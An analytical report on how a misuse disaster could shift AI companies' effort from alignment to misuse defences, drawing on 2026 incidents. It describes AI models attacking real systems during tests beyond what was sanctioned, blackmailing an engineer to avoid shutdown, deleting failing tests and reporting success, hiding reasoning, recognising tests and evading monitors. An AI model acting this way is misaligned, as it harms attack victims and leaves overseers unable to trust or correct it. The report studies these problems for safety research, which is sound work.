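Outside experts disagreed along the same lines in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, said the models in the incidents were following instructions in tests that were not secure enough. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said developers don't know how to make such capable models safe.

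Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute decided to run such tests without internet access until it had stronger controls. Anthropic called the incident a serious alignment failure.

Smaller cases continued to come out in October. A Claude model working on a statistics project inside Anthropic collected public vote counts from a Georgia state website without being asked. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet that didn't belong to it, though the tokens had little real value.

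### The industry's call for stronger cyber defences

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter about cyber defences. The letter warned of a "limited window" to strengthen them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, because attackers might soon use AI against institutions such as hospitals and technology firms. The appeal was mainly about misuse, although it followed a summer of misalignment incidents. Stronger cyber defences would also help keep out a misaligned model, but they would not make the model better aligned.

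Hugging Face had asked for something similar. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to provide details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A victim would naturally ask for this, because it needs much the same protection whether the attacker is a person or a model. After a large attack of either kind, many more victims would ask for defences.

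Security professionals also preferred remedies they already had. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several who thought companies could largely control AI agents with established methods. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, recommended monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". As Kingdon's theory would predict, specialists in another field already had a solution and argued that the problem fell within their field, even when the incident was a case of misalignment.

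Besides joint responses on defence, company leaders and staff signed a letter, Pacing the Frontier, which supported coordinating the speed of AI development. Slower development would give alignment researchers more time, even if their funding did not increase.

After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that it should keep developing and releasing models that attackers can use because the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. It noted that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. This is close to the reply Yudkowsky and Soares expected from AI companies, that the solution to misuse is more capable AI.

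Hugging Face's experience partly supports Anthropic's position, because it shows that misuse filters can hinder defenders, who need capable models. During the July attack, Hugging Face asked a closed American model for help, and the model refused because of its safeguards. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A company that builds models capable of cyberattacks also has to test that capability, usually with some safeguards removed. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during such tests, so preparing for misuse had created conditions where misalignment could do real damage. If companies responded to a misuse disaster by building more powerful cyber models, they would need more alignment research to test them safely.

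### Does the kind of incident decide the remedy?

The best comparison comes from Anthropic, which reported on both misuse and its models' own attacks in September 2026. It described responding to misuse by closing accounts, strengthening safeguards and sharing intelligence. Its described response to the models' own attacks included new alignment tests and research into training, as well as better containment. Neither differences between companies nor growing alarm about AI between 2025 and 2026 can explain this contrast.

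The remedies may have differed partly because of what was technically possible. Companies had reduced the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so a better jailbreak filter would not have helped. OpenAI also had its own strong reason to act, because its models had got into its research systems. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts and continue training as before.

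OpenAI's actions also had several overlapping causes, so it would be a mistake to credit them all to one incident. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Astra's possible Critical rating and the speed of research had also played a part. In September, however, a spokesperson attributed the pause to Hugging Face. Both accounts may be true.

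Some of the alignment work started even earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its training process. In April the company froze changes to training exercises, also months before it knew of any attack by its models. The incidents probably sped up work that researchers already wanted to do, which would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows.

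Nearly all the evidence about how the companies responded comes from the companies themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to look responsible. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the alignment problems behind the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for a similar inquiry. Those investigations can check what the models did, but they were not designed to establish whether alignment teams received more people or money. Neither company has published a budget that would show this.

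No incident in either group caused mass casualties. If an attack killed thousands of people, a threat intelligence team could not return to normal after closing the accounts and updating the classifiers. Governments and customers would demand much stronger filters, and OpenAI would still have to meet its new alignment requirements before training or releasing a model. Its leaders would have to either keep both sets of requirements and accept a longer delay, or relax the alignment requirements to free engineers for the filters.

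## How much misuse-defence work also serves alignment

If an engineer who improves a misuse filter also makes progress on alignment, counting the people who leave alignment research overstates the loss to it. The two fields clearly overlap somewhat, because people in both train models, try to break them and look at what happens inside them. The overlap is probably largest for detectors that read a model's internal activity, and close to nil for checking a customer's passport.

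### What a filter can't fix

Much alignment research deals with problems unrelated to dangerous subjects. In reward hacking, a model earns credit in training without doing the task, for example by rewriting a test so that broken code passes. A model may deceive its supervisors about what it has done. It may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in every training exercise but not in real use. As models improve, people also have to judge work they can't check themselves, such as a security review of millions of lines of code.

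Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, but deletes the failing test and reports success. A filter for biological weapons would correctly let this answer through, because it contains nothing about pathogens. The filter doesn't check whether the answer is true to what the model did. Even a filter that caught the lie would act too late to stop the model from learning in training that cheating is rewarded.

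Anthropic found in 2026 that leading models in simulated workplaces sometimes altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act on their behalf. A filter designed to detect weapons or malware content would probably not have stopped any of this.

Filters can still stop a misaligned model when it tries something they forbid. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards when they attacked real systems in the summer of 2026. In an ordinary product, those safeguards might have blocked some of the same actions, whether a criminal or the model initiated them. But the models would have been just as willing to do harm, and could have done it in ways the safeguards didn't cover.

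Work on jailbreaks is closer to alignment research than work on filters is, and some researchers count compliance with jailbreaks as an alignment failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

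All ten failures have public benchmarks, so an agent can test whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Jailbreak work therefore overlaps mostly with the part of alignment that AI may soon do cheaply. If alignment lost its researchers on the hard problems and gained jailbreak fixes, the fixes would make up for less of the loss than they appeared to, because AI might soon have produced them anyway.

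### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it more plausibly counts as alignment work than any filter does. If refusing harmful requests taught a model that it shouldn't harm people, that lesson would also apply when nobody had asked it for anything harmful.

Early evidence was discouraging. In 2025, Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* research put models in fictional situations where they could reach their goals only by doing harm, and the models consistently chose harm over failure. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent such behaviour.

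*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure in Claude 4 mainly to how the model was trained to avoid harm. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, and what it learned did not carry over well enough to acting as an agent.

They then tried to fix the problem in several ways, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

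| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations in which the AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the last row's conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look little like the tests. Surprisingly, they worked as well as the larger set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

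Training on cases similar to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on ethical advice did best overall on those audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

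Companies often train refusals narrowly. When testers find a jailbreak, engineers train the model on examples of refusing it. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sensible for a specific jailbreak, but their results suggest it would do little for the model's conduct elsewhere. Training against one symptom of a broader problem can even be harmful, because a good test score then hides the underlying fault.

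Refusal training can also help alignment if it is varied enough, and probably helps more if it teaches reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary exercises in declining harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task, and the user's request stayed the same. Models trained on a mix that included these exercises improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than models trained on the plain exercises. But a company trying to get a model back on sale after an attack would have little incentive to do this extra work, since narrower refusal training would pass the jailbreak test.

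The results also do not show that teaching ethical reasoning solves alignment. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in exercises that encourage it. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to some tests on older models, while Lindsey was describing Anthropic's wider experience.

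A low score can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said the same model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised when it was being tested. Training on near-copies of a test could plausibly teach a model to recognise the test.

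Owain Evans, who studies how training changes a model's character, has found something similar in models that became misaligned after training on bad data. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans described three common remedies, including diluting the bad data with good data and retraining the model afterwards. After these remedies, the models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but certain prompts often brought the misalignment back.

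### Detectors that read text, and detectors that read the model

A classifier that reads text leaves the model's aims alone, so any benefit to alignment has to come from the methods engineers develop while building it. Automated attack is one of these methods. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty together. (A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses.)

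Alignment researchers could use a similar system to search for situations in which a model deceives its supervisors. It would be harder to tell when this search had succeeded than when a search for jailbreaks had, because a successful deception produces an answer that looks fine rather than one that is visibly dangerous.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity are more useful for alignment. Anthropic's newest constitutional classifier includes one, and researchers can examine the same kind of data for thoughts that the model doesn't write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more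 information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used this method and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Such methods are becoming more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Over the past year, Lindsey's team has shifted its focus from a long-term project to understand neural networks fully to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words.

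A company that had built fast internal detectors for its weapons filter could reuse much of the engineering to detect deception, but it would need new training examples. Engineers can generate thousands of labelled conversations about pathogens. Nobody has a comparable collection of real models' deceptive thoughts, because it is hard to establish which thoughts are deceptive.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested a method that needs no labelled examples. It selects individual neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, so the method served both misuse defence and alignment. But on harmful text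 the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team under pressure to fix a weapons filter would sensibly choose such a classifier, which is less useful for alignment.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A jailbreak can't extract instructions for growing a pathogen from a model that never learned them. Developers can leave the material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of cyber attacks, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Leaving the material out from the start avoids that problem but also deprives legitimate users of the knowledge. In 2026, Anthropic studied a compromise that confines knowledge with both peaceful and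 harmful uses to separate modules inside the model, which the company can switch on or off.

Removing knowledge from a model also limits the damage it could do if it were misaligned, but doesn't change its goals. This helps less against misalignment than against misuse, because misaligned behaviour can depend on knowledge that no developer will remove. For example, a model that cheats on programming tasks needs to know about programming.

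Alignment researchers benefit more from general control over training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their main training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have been trained on it. Engineers who can reliably keep a subject out of training data could do the same for future alignment tests. People who can write and screen large amounts of training text for a refusal project could also produce the kind of documents and stories that reduced blackmail.

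### The debate about robustness

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to work on adversarial robustness, which means making a system behave properly even when someone is trying to fool it. Some already valued it for alignment. If people can't check a powerful model's work, they may have to rely on another AI to score it, and training will then push the powerful model towards whatever answers the scorer overrates. If a human attacker can fool the scorer, the model can probably learn to fool it too.

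Supporters added that robustness would prevent catastrophic misuse. Models at the time did not refuse reliably. Attack prompts designed on an open model got GPT-4 to misbehave 46.9% of the time, though Claude 2 only 2.1%. Even after ten years and thousands of papers, the best image classifiers still misclassified about three in ten pictures that an attacker could slightly alter. Supporters thought that researchers had used unrealistic tests and could do better. They suggested that robustness work should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' output.

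The main objection was that companies could prevent most misuse without solving robustness. Under one proposal, a company would remove biology from its main model and offer a separate biology model to users who had proved their identity. Several different detectors would screen that model's traffic, people would review the most suspicious conversations, and the company would ban attackers and report them to the police.

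The critics supported this with a calculation. Suppose a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers, and the detectors catch each dangerous question only 5% of the time. The detectors would still catch the attacker at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, as long as they flagged few enough harmless questions for people to review. This assumes that each question carries an independent chance of being caught, but an attacker who found a disguise that worked once could reuse it. The calculation also fails if a handful of very good answers would be enough.

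Supporters replied that the plan still depended on automated detectors and would be expensive if those were weak. They estimated that having people read every message, even at $5 an hour, would cost $6.25 a month per user of a $20 ChatGPT subscription. They also expected models that accept images to be harder to protect.

Some critics also objected that preventing misuse was not the best use of a safety researcher's time. A serious incident could ruin an AI company, so companies already had a strong commercial reason to prevent one.

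Events since then have partly supported both sides. Robustness improved, as the supporters expected, notably in Anthropic's newest classifier. But companies achieved this largely in the way the critics proposed, by surrounding the model with detectors, identity checks and account bans.

The critics' plan makes misuse-defence work less useful for alignment, because it relies on closing an attacker's account after a few attempts. A model in training can make millions of attempts to fool the system that scores it, with no ban to stop it, and can learn from every success. Alignment needs a scorer that can withstand that many attempts, but companies have found a way to manage human attackers without building one.

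Work on AI monitors has run into the same difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic built SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of records of evasive behaviour that exploits blind spots in leading monitoring systems. Some monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's own plausible reasoning misled them, and a defence against garbled attack strings would not have helped.

### Identity checks and locked-up weights

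Identity checks help a company verify who is using its model, but they don't change the model itself. OpenAI's checks on network defenders, for example, work the same way whatever aims the model has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless list know-your-customer rules among measures that may reduce both misuse and the risk of AI systems taking over. They explain little about how such rules would reduce the risk of takeover. The most plausible benefit is indirect, since vetting could let outside alignment researchers study less restricted versions of a model.

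Protecting model weights does more for alignment, because a misaligned system might try to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control. The limit on outgoing data that Anthropic introduced in 2025 would slow down such a system as well as a human thief. Better isolation of test environments would also have prevented the damage in most of the 2026 incidents, although the models would still have been willing to cause it.

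Security engineers do most of this work, so expanding it would take few people from alignment research. But it can slow that research down, as OpenAI's move to more secure systems did after the Hugging Face incident.

### When alignment work helps attackers

The two kinds of work can also conflict, because an attacker needs a system that follows instructions. One technique that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine, training a model to be helpful and honest, improves its answers on all subjects, including pathogens. Developers also train models to be harmless to counteract this, but users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

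They make the same argument about representation engineering, in which developers steer a model by inserting patterns into its internal activity. The technique can make a model more or less honest, depending on who uses it. For now it is mostly available to developers and anyone else who has the weights. Corrigibility, a common goal of alignment research, is another example. It means that people can correct or redirect a system after building it, so a fully corrigible system would also accept redirection by a dictator who had seized the company.

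Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for robustness, because it stabilises a system's behaviour without making the system more obedient. But they acknowledge in a footnote that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, which would be a serious problem if the system started with bad aims.

Their conclusion, which they call speculative, concerns future systems that surpass people at almost all intellectual work, and they examine only a few techniques. The argument is also much stronger for some kinds of alignment research than for others. An attacker can use better steering but gains very little from a method for detecting whether a model is lying. Companies would probably develop most steering techniques even without alignment researchers, because obedient models sell.

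After a misuse disaster, people could use this argument to justify cutting alignment research, since the model in the attack would have done what its user wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a different conclusion from it, recommending more work on robustness and AI control (ways to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and, above all, better governance.

### Putting a number on the overlap

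The formula from the start of this report counts only work that people classify as alignment. To include the overlap, let t be the transfer fraction, the part of misuse-defence work that also advances alignment. If all safety effort outside alignment is misuse defence, effective alignment effort is

E × (s + t(1 − s))

In the invented example, total effort rises from 100 units to 130 while alignment's share falls from 50% to 30%. Suppose t, the fraction of misuse-defence work that also serves alignment, is 0.2. Before the attack, effective alignment effort is 100 × (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 60 units. Afterwards it is 130 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 57.2 units. This is a loss of about 5%, compared with 22% if t were zero.

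The table shows the result for other values of t. The last column is for the case where the company can't find more people, so the total stays at 100.

| Transfer fraction t | Change if the total rises to 130 | Change if the total stays at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −22% | −40% |
| 0.1 | −13% | −33% |
| 0.2 | −5% | −27% |
| 0.27 | About 0 | −23% |
| 0.4 | +8% | −17% |

With new money, alignment breaks even when t is about 0.27 (11/41), because misuse defence gains 41 units while alignment loses 11. Without new people, alignment loses unless t is 1, which would mean that misuse defence helps alignment as much as alignment research does.

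Nobody has measured t, and a single average could mislead because the work a company adds after an attack may transfer less than the work it was already doing. Suppose the original 50 units of misuse defence have a t of 0.2, but the 41 new ones go to narrow jailbreak fixes and customer checks with a t of 0.05. Effective alignment effort then falls from 60 units to about 51, a loss of 15%. If the new units went to detectors of internal activity with a t of 0.5, effective effort would rise to 69.5 units. The kind of defence work the company chooses could therefore matter more than how much it adds.

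The formula also assumes that transferred work can replace an equal amount of any other alignment work. But most of the overlap is in monitoring and in fixing faults that researchers can already measure. Research on how models acquire their aims might gain nothing from a surge in misuse defence, even if the average t is high.

Misuse-defence work could also become less useful for alignment as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. If the hardest alignment problems are still to come, today's overlap is weak evidence that misuse-defence work will help solve them.

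A company could roughly estimate t from its own records by checking which of its alignment researchers' tools came from misuse teams and how long they would have taken to build separately. It could also run a comparison like the one Kutasov and colleagues ran, training a model on a new batch of refusal exercises and measuring whether its behaviour improved on alignment tests unrelated to refusing.

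## Whether the shift would be a mistake, and what could limit it

Cutting alignment research could be the right decision even if nothing replaces the lost effort. A company that moves ten researchers to its misuse filters gives up whatever they would have learned about alignment and gets better protection against attackers. The move is a mistake only if the lost research was worth more than the added protection. That depends on how much ten more people would add to each job, and they might not add more by working on the greater danger.

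### The case for the shift

Catastrophic misuse may become possible with weaker AI than a takeover would need. A terrorist already has the motive, chooses the target and does the laboratory work, so a model only has to fill gaps in the terrorist's knowledge. To take over, a system would have to make its own plans, hide them and resist attempts to switch it off. So someone who thinks a takeover would be far worse could still want to deal with misuse first.

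*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At 1.5%, the expected toll is at least 1,500 deaths a year.

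A disaster would also be evidence that people had underrated the risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual risk of an attack is 0.3% and a 10% chance that it is 1.5%, for an average of 0.42%. An attack is five times as likely under the higher figure, so if one happens, the company should use Bayes' rule to raise that figure's probability to about 36%, which brings its average estimate to 0.73%. That justifies a good deal more spending on defences, but it doesn't make a second attack likely. The update would be larger for a company that had considered much higher figures plausible, or if the attack gave other people a method to copy.

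Forecasters have made similarly modest changes in response to weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. They predicted that the risk would only double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from the models.

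Preventing a second attack could help alignment research too. After two attacks in quick succession, governments might take over AI companies, impose secrecy or race to build AI weapons, any of which would make careful research difficult. Some misuse defences would also stop a misaligned model. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three main attacks its models carried out during tests.

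### The case against

Misuse is easier to prevent than misalignment, because an attacker has to get past account bans, DNA screening and the police. A company that fails to stop one attacker can also improve its defences before the next. AI companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse, which a disaster would strengthen. With many other people joining the work, ten alignment researchers who switched to it might add little after the first few months.

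Misalignment is harder to detect and correct than misuse, as Stein-Perlman argued in 2025, and researchers may need years to find methods that work. They would need those methods before a misaligned system took control, because the system could then prevent people from correcting it.

The difference in stakes can outweigh almost any difference in urgency. Suppose a team working on misuse for a year lowers the annual risk of the epidemic above from 1.5% to 1.4%. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the team prevents about 100 expected deaths. An alignment team would prevent as many by lowering the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in 80 million.

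That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because nobody can measure a change of one in 80 million. If a second attack made governments reckless about AI, it could easily raise the chance of a takeover by more than that. An engineered pandemic could also kill far more than 100,000 people. The calculation still shows that someone who cares mainly about human survival should judge misuse work largely by how it affects the chance of extinction, including through its effects on politics.

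Some people argue that estimates of takeover risk should be lower, because society will face a takeover only if it first survives misuse. The correction is probably small. If the chance of a takeover is 15% once society has survived misuse, and there is a 10% chance that misuse ends advanced AI development first, the overall chance is 13.5%. An attack that killed a million people would leave the chip factories and most AI companies standing, so development could continue.

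Misuse could threaten human survival more directly if someone told every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. Stopping that person would leave very little extra time to solve alignment, because a model able to obey the order would be about as capable as one able to take over for its own reasons.

How long the shift lasts matters as much as its size. Lending researchers to a filter team for six months takes up a twentieth of the time left if AI capable of a takeover is ten years away, and a quarter if it is two years away. An emergency loan after an attack is therefore fairly easy to defend if the researchers have skills the filter team lacks. A permanent transfer is much harder to defend, since the company could use those six months to hire and train other people.

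### Wei Dai's argument

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, gives a reason to think the shift could do more damage than staff counts would show. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well release a system that still has it.

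Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release, so advanced AI arrives sooner and there is less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback, and researchers and funders tend to neglect it.

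Dai thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible. Leaders who understand a problem will delay releasing systems until someone solves it, but they may never use a solution to a problem they can't see. By the same reasoning, work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if others are still hidden. Dai wants organisations to watch for that moment and change direction.

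Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help with terrorism on demand, such as by building bioweapons. A misuse disaster would make that problem even more legible. Suppose a company can't release its next model until it has a better filter, which will take 12 months to build. Its ten alignment researchers can do 120 researcher-months of work before the release. If the company moves five of them to the filter team and the filter is ready in eight months, the other five can do only 40. The alignment work done before release falls by two thirds, rather than half, because the release also comes sooner.

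Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a company should leave its filter unfixed to gain time, which would be hard to defend to the victims of a second attack. It is more useful as a warning against releasing a model too soon. A company that solves its misuse problem quickly could wait until its alignment researchers have caught up.

### Replies to Dai

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for visible problems to be solved before deploying AI. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, solving a visible problem doesn't make companies release a model sooner, and a better filter makes the released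 model safer.

Dai answered that the argument still works if "legible" is replaced by "actually likely to gate deployment". Such problems do exist. Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 if it had had no biology filters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that the company's tests had missed. They wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access. After a misuse disaster, with governments and the public watching, leaders would be even more likely to wait, so Dai's argument is probably strongest then.

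Another reader objected that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Dai had acknowledged that legibility is a spectrum and simplified it for ease of explanation. The objection matters because researchers rarely know in advance whether an experiment will solve a problem or reveal it. Anthropic's blackmail tests, for example, turned a theoretical worry into behaviour that anyone could understand. Work on misuse defences can help in this way even when the defences fail. One reader suggested that research showing that attackers keep winning could support a more cautious policy.

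Work on visible problems may also be necessary preparation for hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. On this view, researchers had to learn how to align current models before they could align models too capable for people to supervise. Dai asked in reply whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable.

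One reader argued the opposite, that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has just become legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in the laboratory and test solutions, shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Dai compares problems of equal difficulty, but legible problems are usually easier to make progress on. This is a good reply for alignment, but a weaker justification for extra work on misuse, which has been legible for years.

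Another reader, who worried more about side effects than about the schedule, replied that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. Their main example was training on human feedback. Narrow refusal training can also do this.

### Where misalignment falls after 2026

In 2025 it was reasonable to think that the people who run companies and governments would find most misalignment hard to recognise or understand. The attacks that AI models carried out in 2026 made part of the problem clear to them. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold that August to gather more evidence of alignment. In September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told the subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack and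 similar risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

People now notice misalignment mainly when it harms someone. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes less obvious faults, mostly in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On very hard tasks, the models often produced extremely misleading work, and they sometimes invented excuses for stopping early. This evidence comes mostly from one person's experience, but it fits the general problem. Customers are least likely to notice faults in work they can't easily check, so companies get few complaints about those faults.

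Even dangerous behaviour can stay hidden from people looking for it. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the PyPI case. Its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its first search for incidents, across about 141,000 records, missed one of the four. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as bad.

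So Dai's argument now applies to some alignment research as well as to misuse work. Stopping models from breaking out of tests lets a company resume training even though subtler faults remain. After a misuse disaster, a company could protect its alignment team and still lose the most valuable research if the whole team worked on faults that were already delaying a release. Researchers studying problems that no current test detects would be the most likely to be moved to misuse filters, because their managers would find it hardest to justify keeping them on that work.

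### Restrictions that shut out researchers

Restricting access to models can obstruct alignment research without taking any staff from it. After an attack, a company might offer its strongest models only to vetted customers or keep them for its own staff. That would make them harder for criminals to use, but outside researchers would see only weaker models, while the company could go on using the strongest ones to develop better AI. If a model is too dangerous for the public, the company also has to ask whether it is safe to use internally, since a misaligned model may have access to the company's code and computers.

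Dai's argument gives some reason to welcome a delayed release, because it allows more time to find hidden problems. However, the company's internal use of the model can speed up the next generation of models, which reduces that extra time. The company may also be the only one to benefit from this use. One expert in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called the centralisation of power perhaps the "most stubbornly persistent risk", since AI developers are often best placed to capture AI's benefits.

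Outsiders can still study a restricted model if the company lets them, but what they can check depends on the terms of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its misalignment risk on behalf of METR. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check the evidence by experimenting on the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

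METR has much better terms for investigating the attacks by Anthropic's models. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation with wide access to records, and to let employees share confidential information. OpenAI has gone further by bringing outsiders into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

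These arrangements show that a company can keep a model away from criminals and still let some independent researchers study it. They are a poor substitute for wide access, because the company chooses whom to admit and may never invite a university researcher with an unusual idea. After an attack, a government that limits access to a model could require the company to admit alignment researchers on similar terms. It could also rely more on DNA screening, which makes a biological attack harder without restricting research on any model. Freely downloadable weights need stricter treatment, since nobody can withdraw them once people have copies.

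### Ways to limit a harmful shift

The most direct protection is to set aside people and computing power for alignment before an attack. The precedents are mixed. OpenAI promised computing power for alignment in 2023 but reportedly never kept the promise. After the Hugging Face attack, however, it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems ahead of other research. This gave alignment priority for a scarce resource during an emergency, though that emergency was a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

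A protected budget should cover working time as well as positions, or it could miss informal loans of staff like the FBI's. Managers could still lend alignment researchers to a filter team, but each loan would need an end date, and the company would publish the total time alignment had lost. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after the Hugging Face attack. A company that did the same after a misuse disaster could move staff from frontier training to its filters instead of taking people from alignment.

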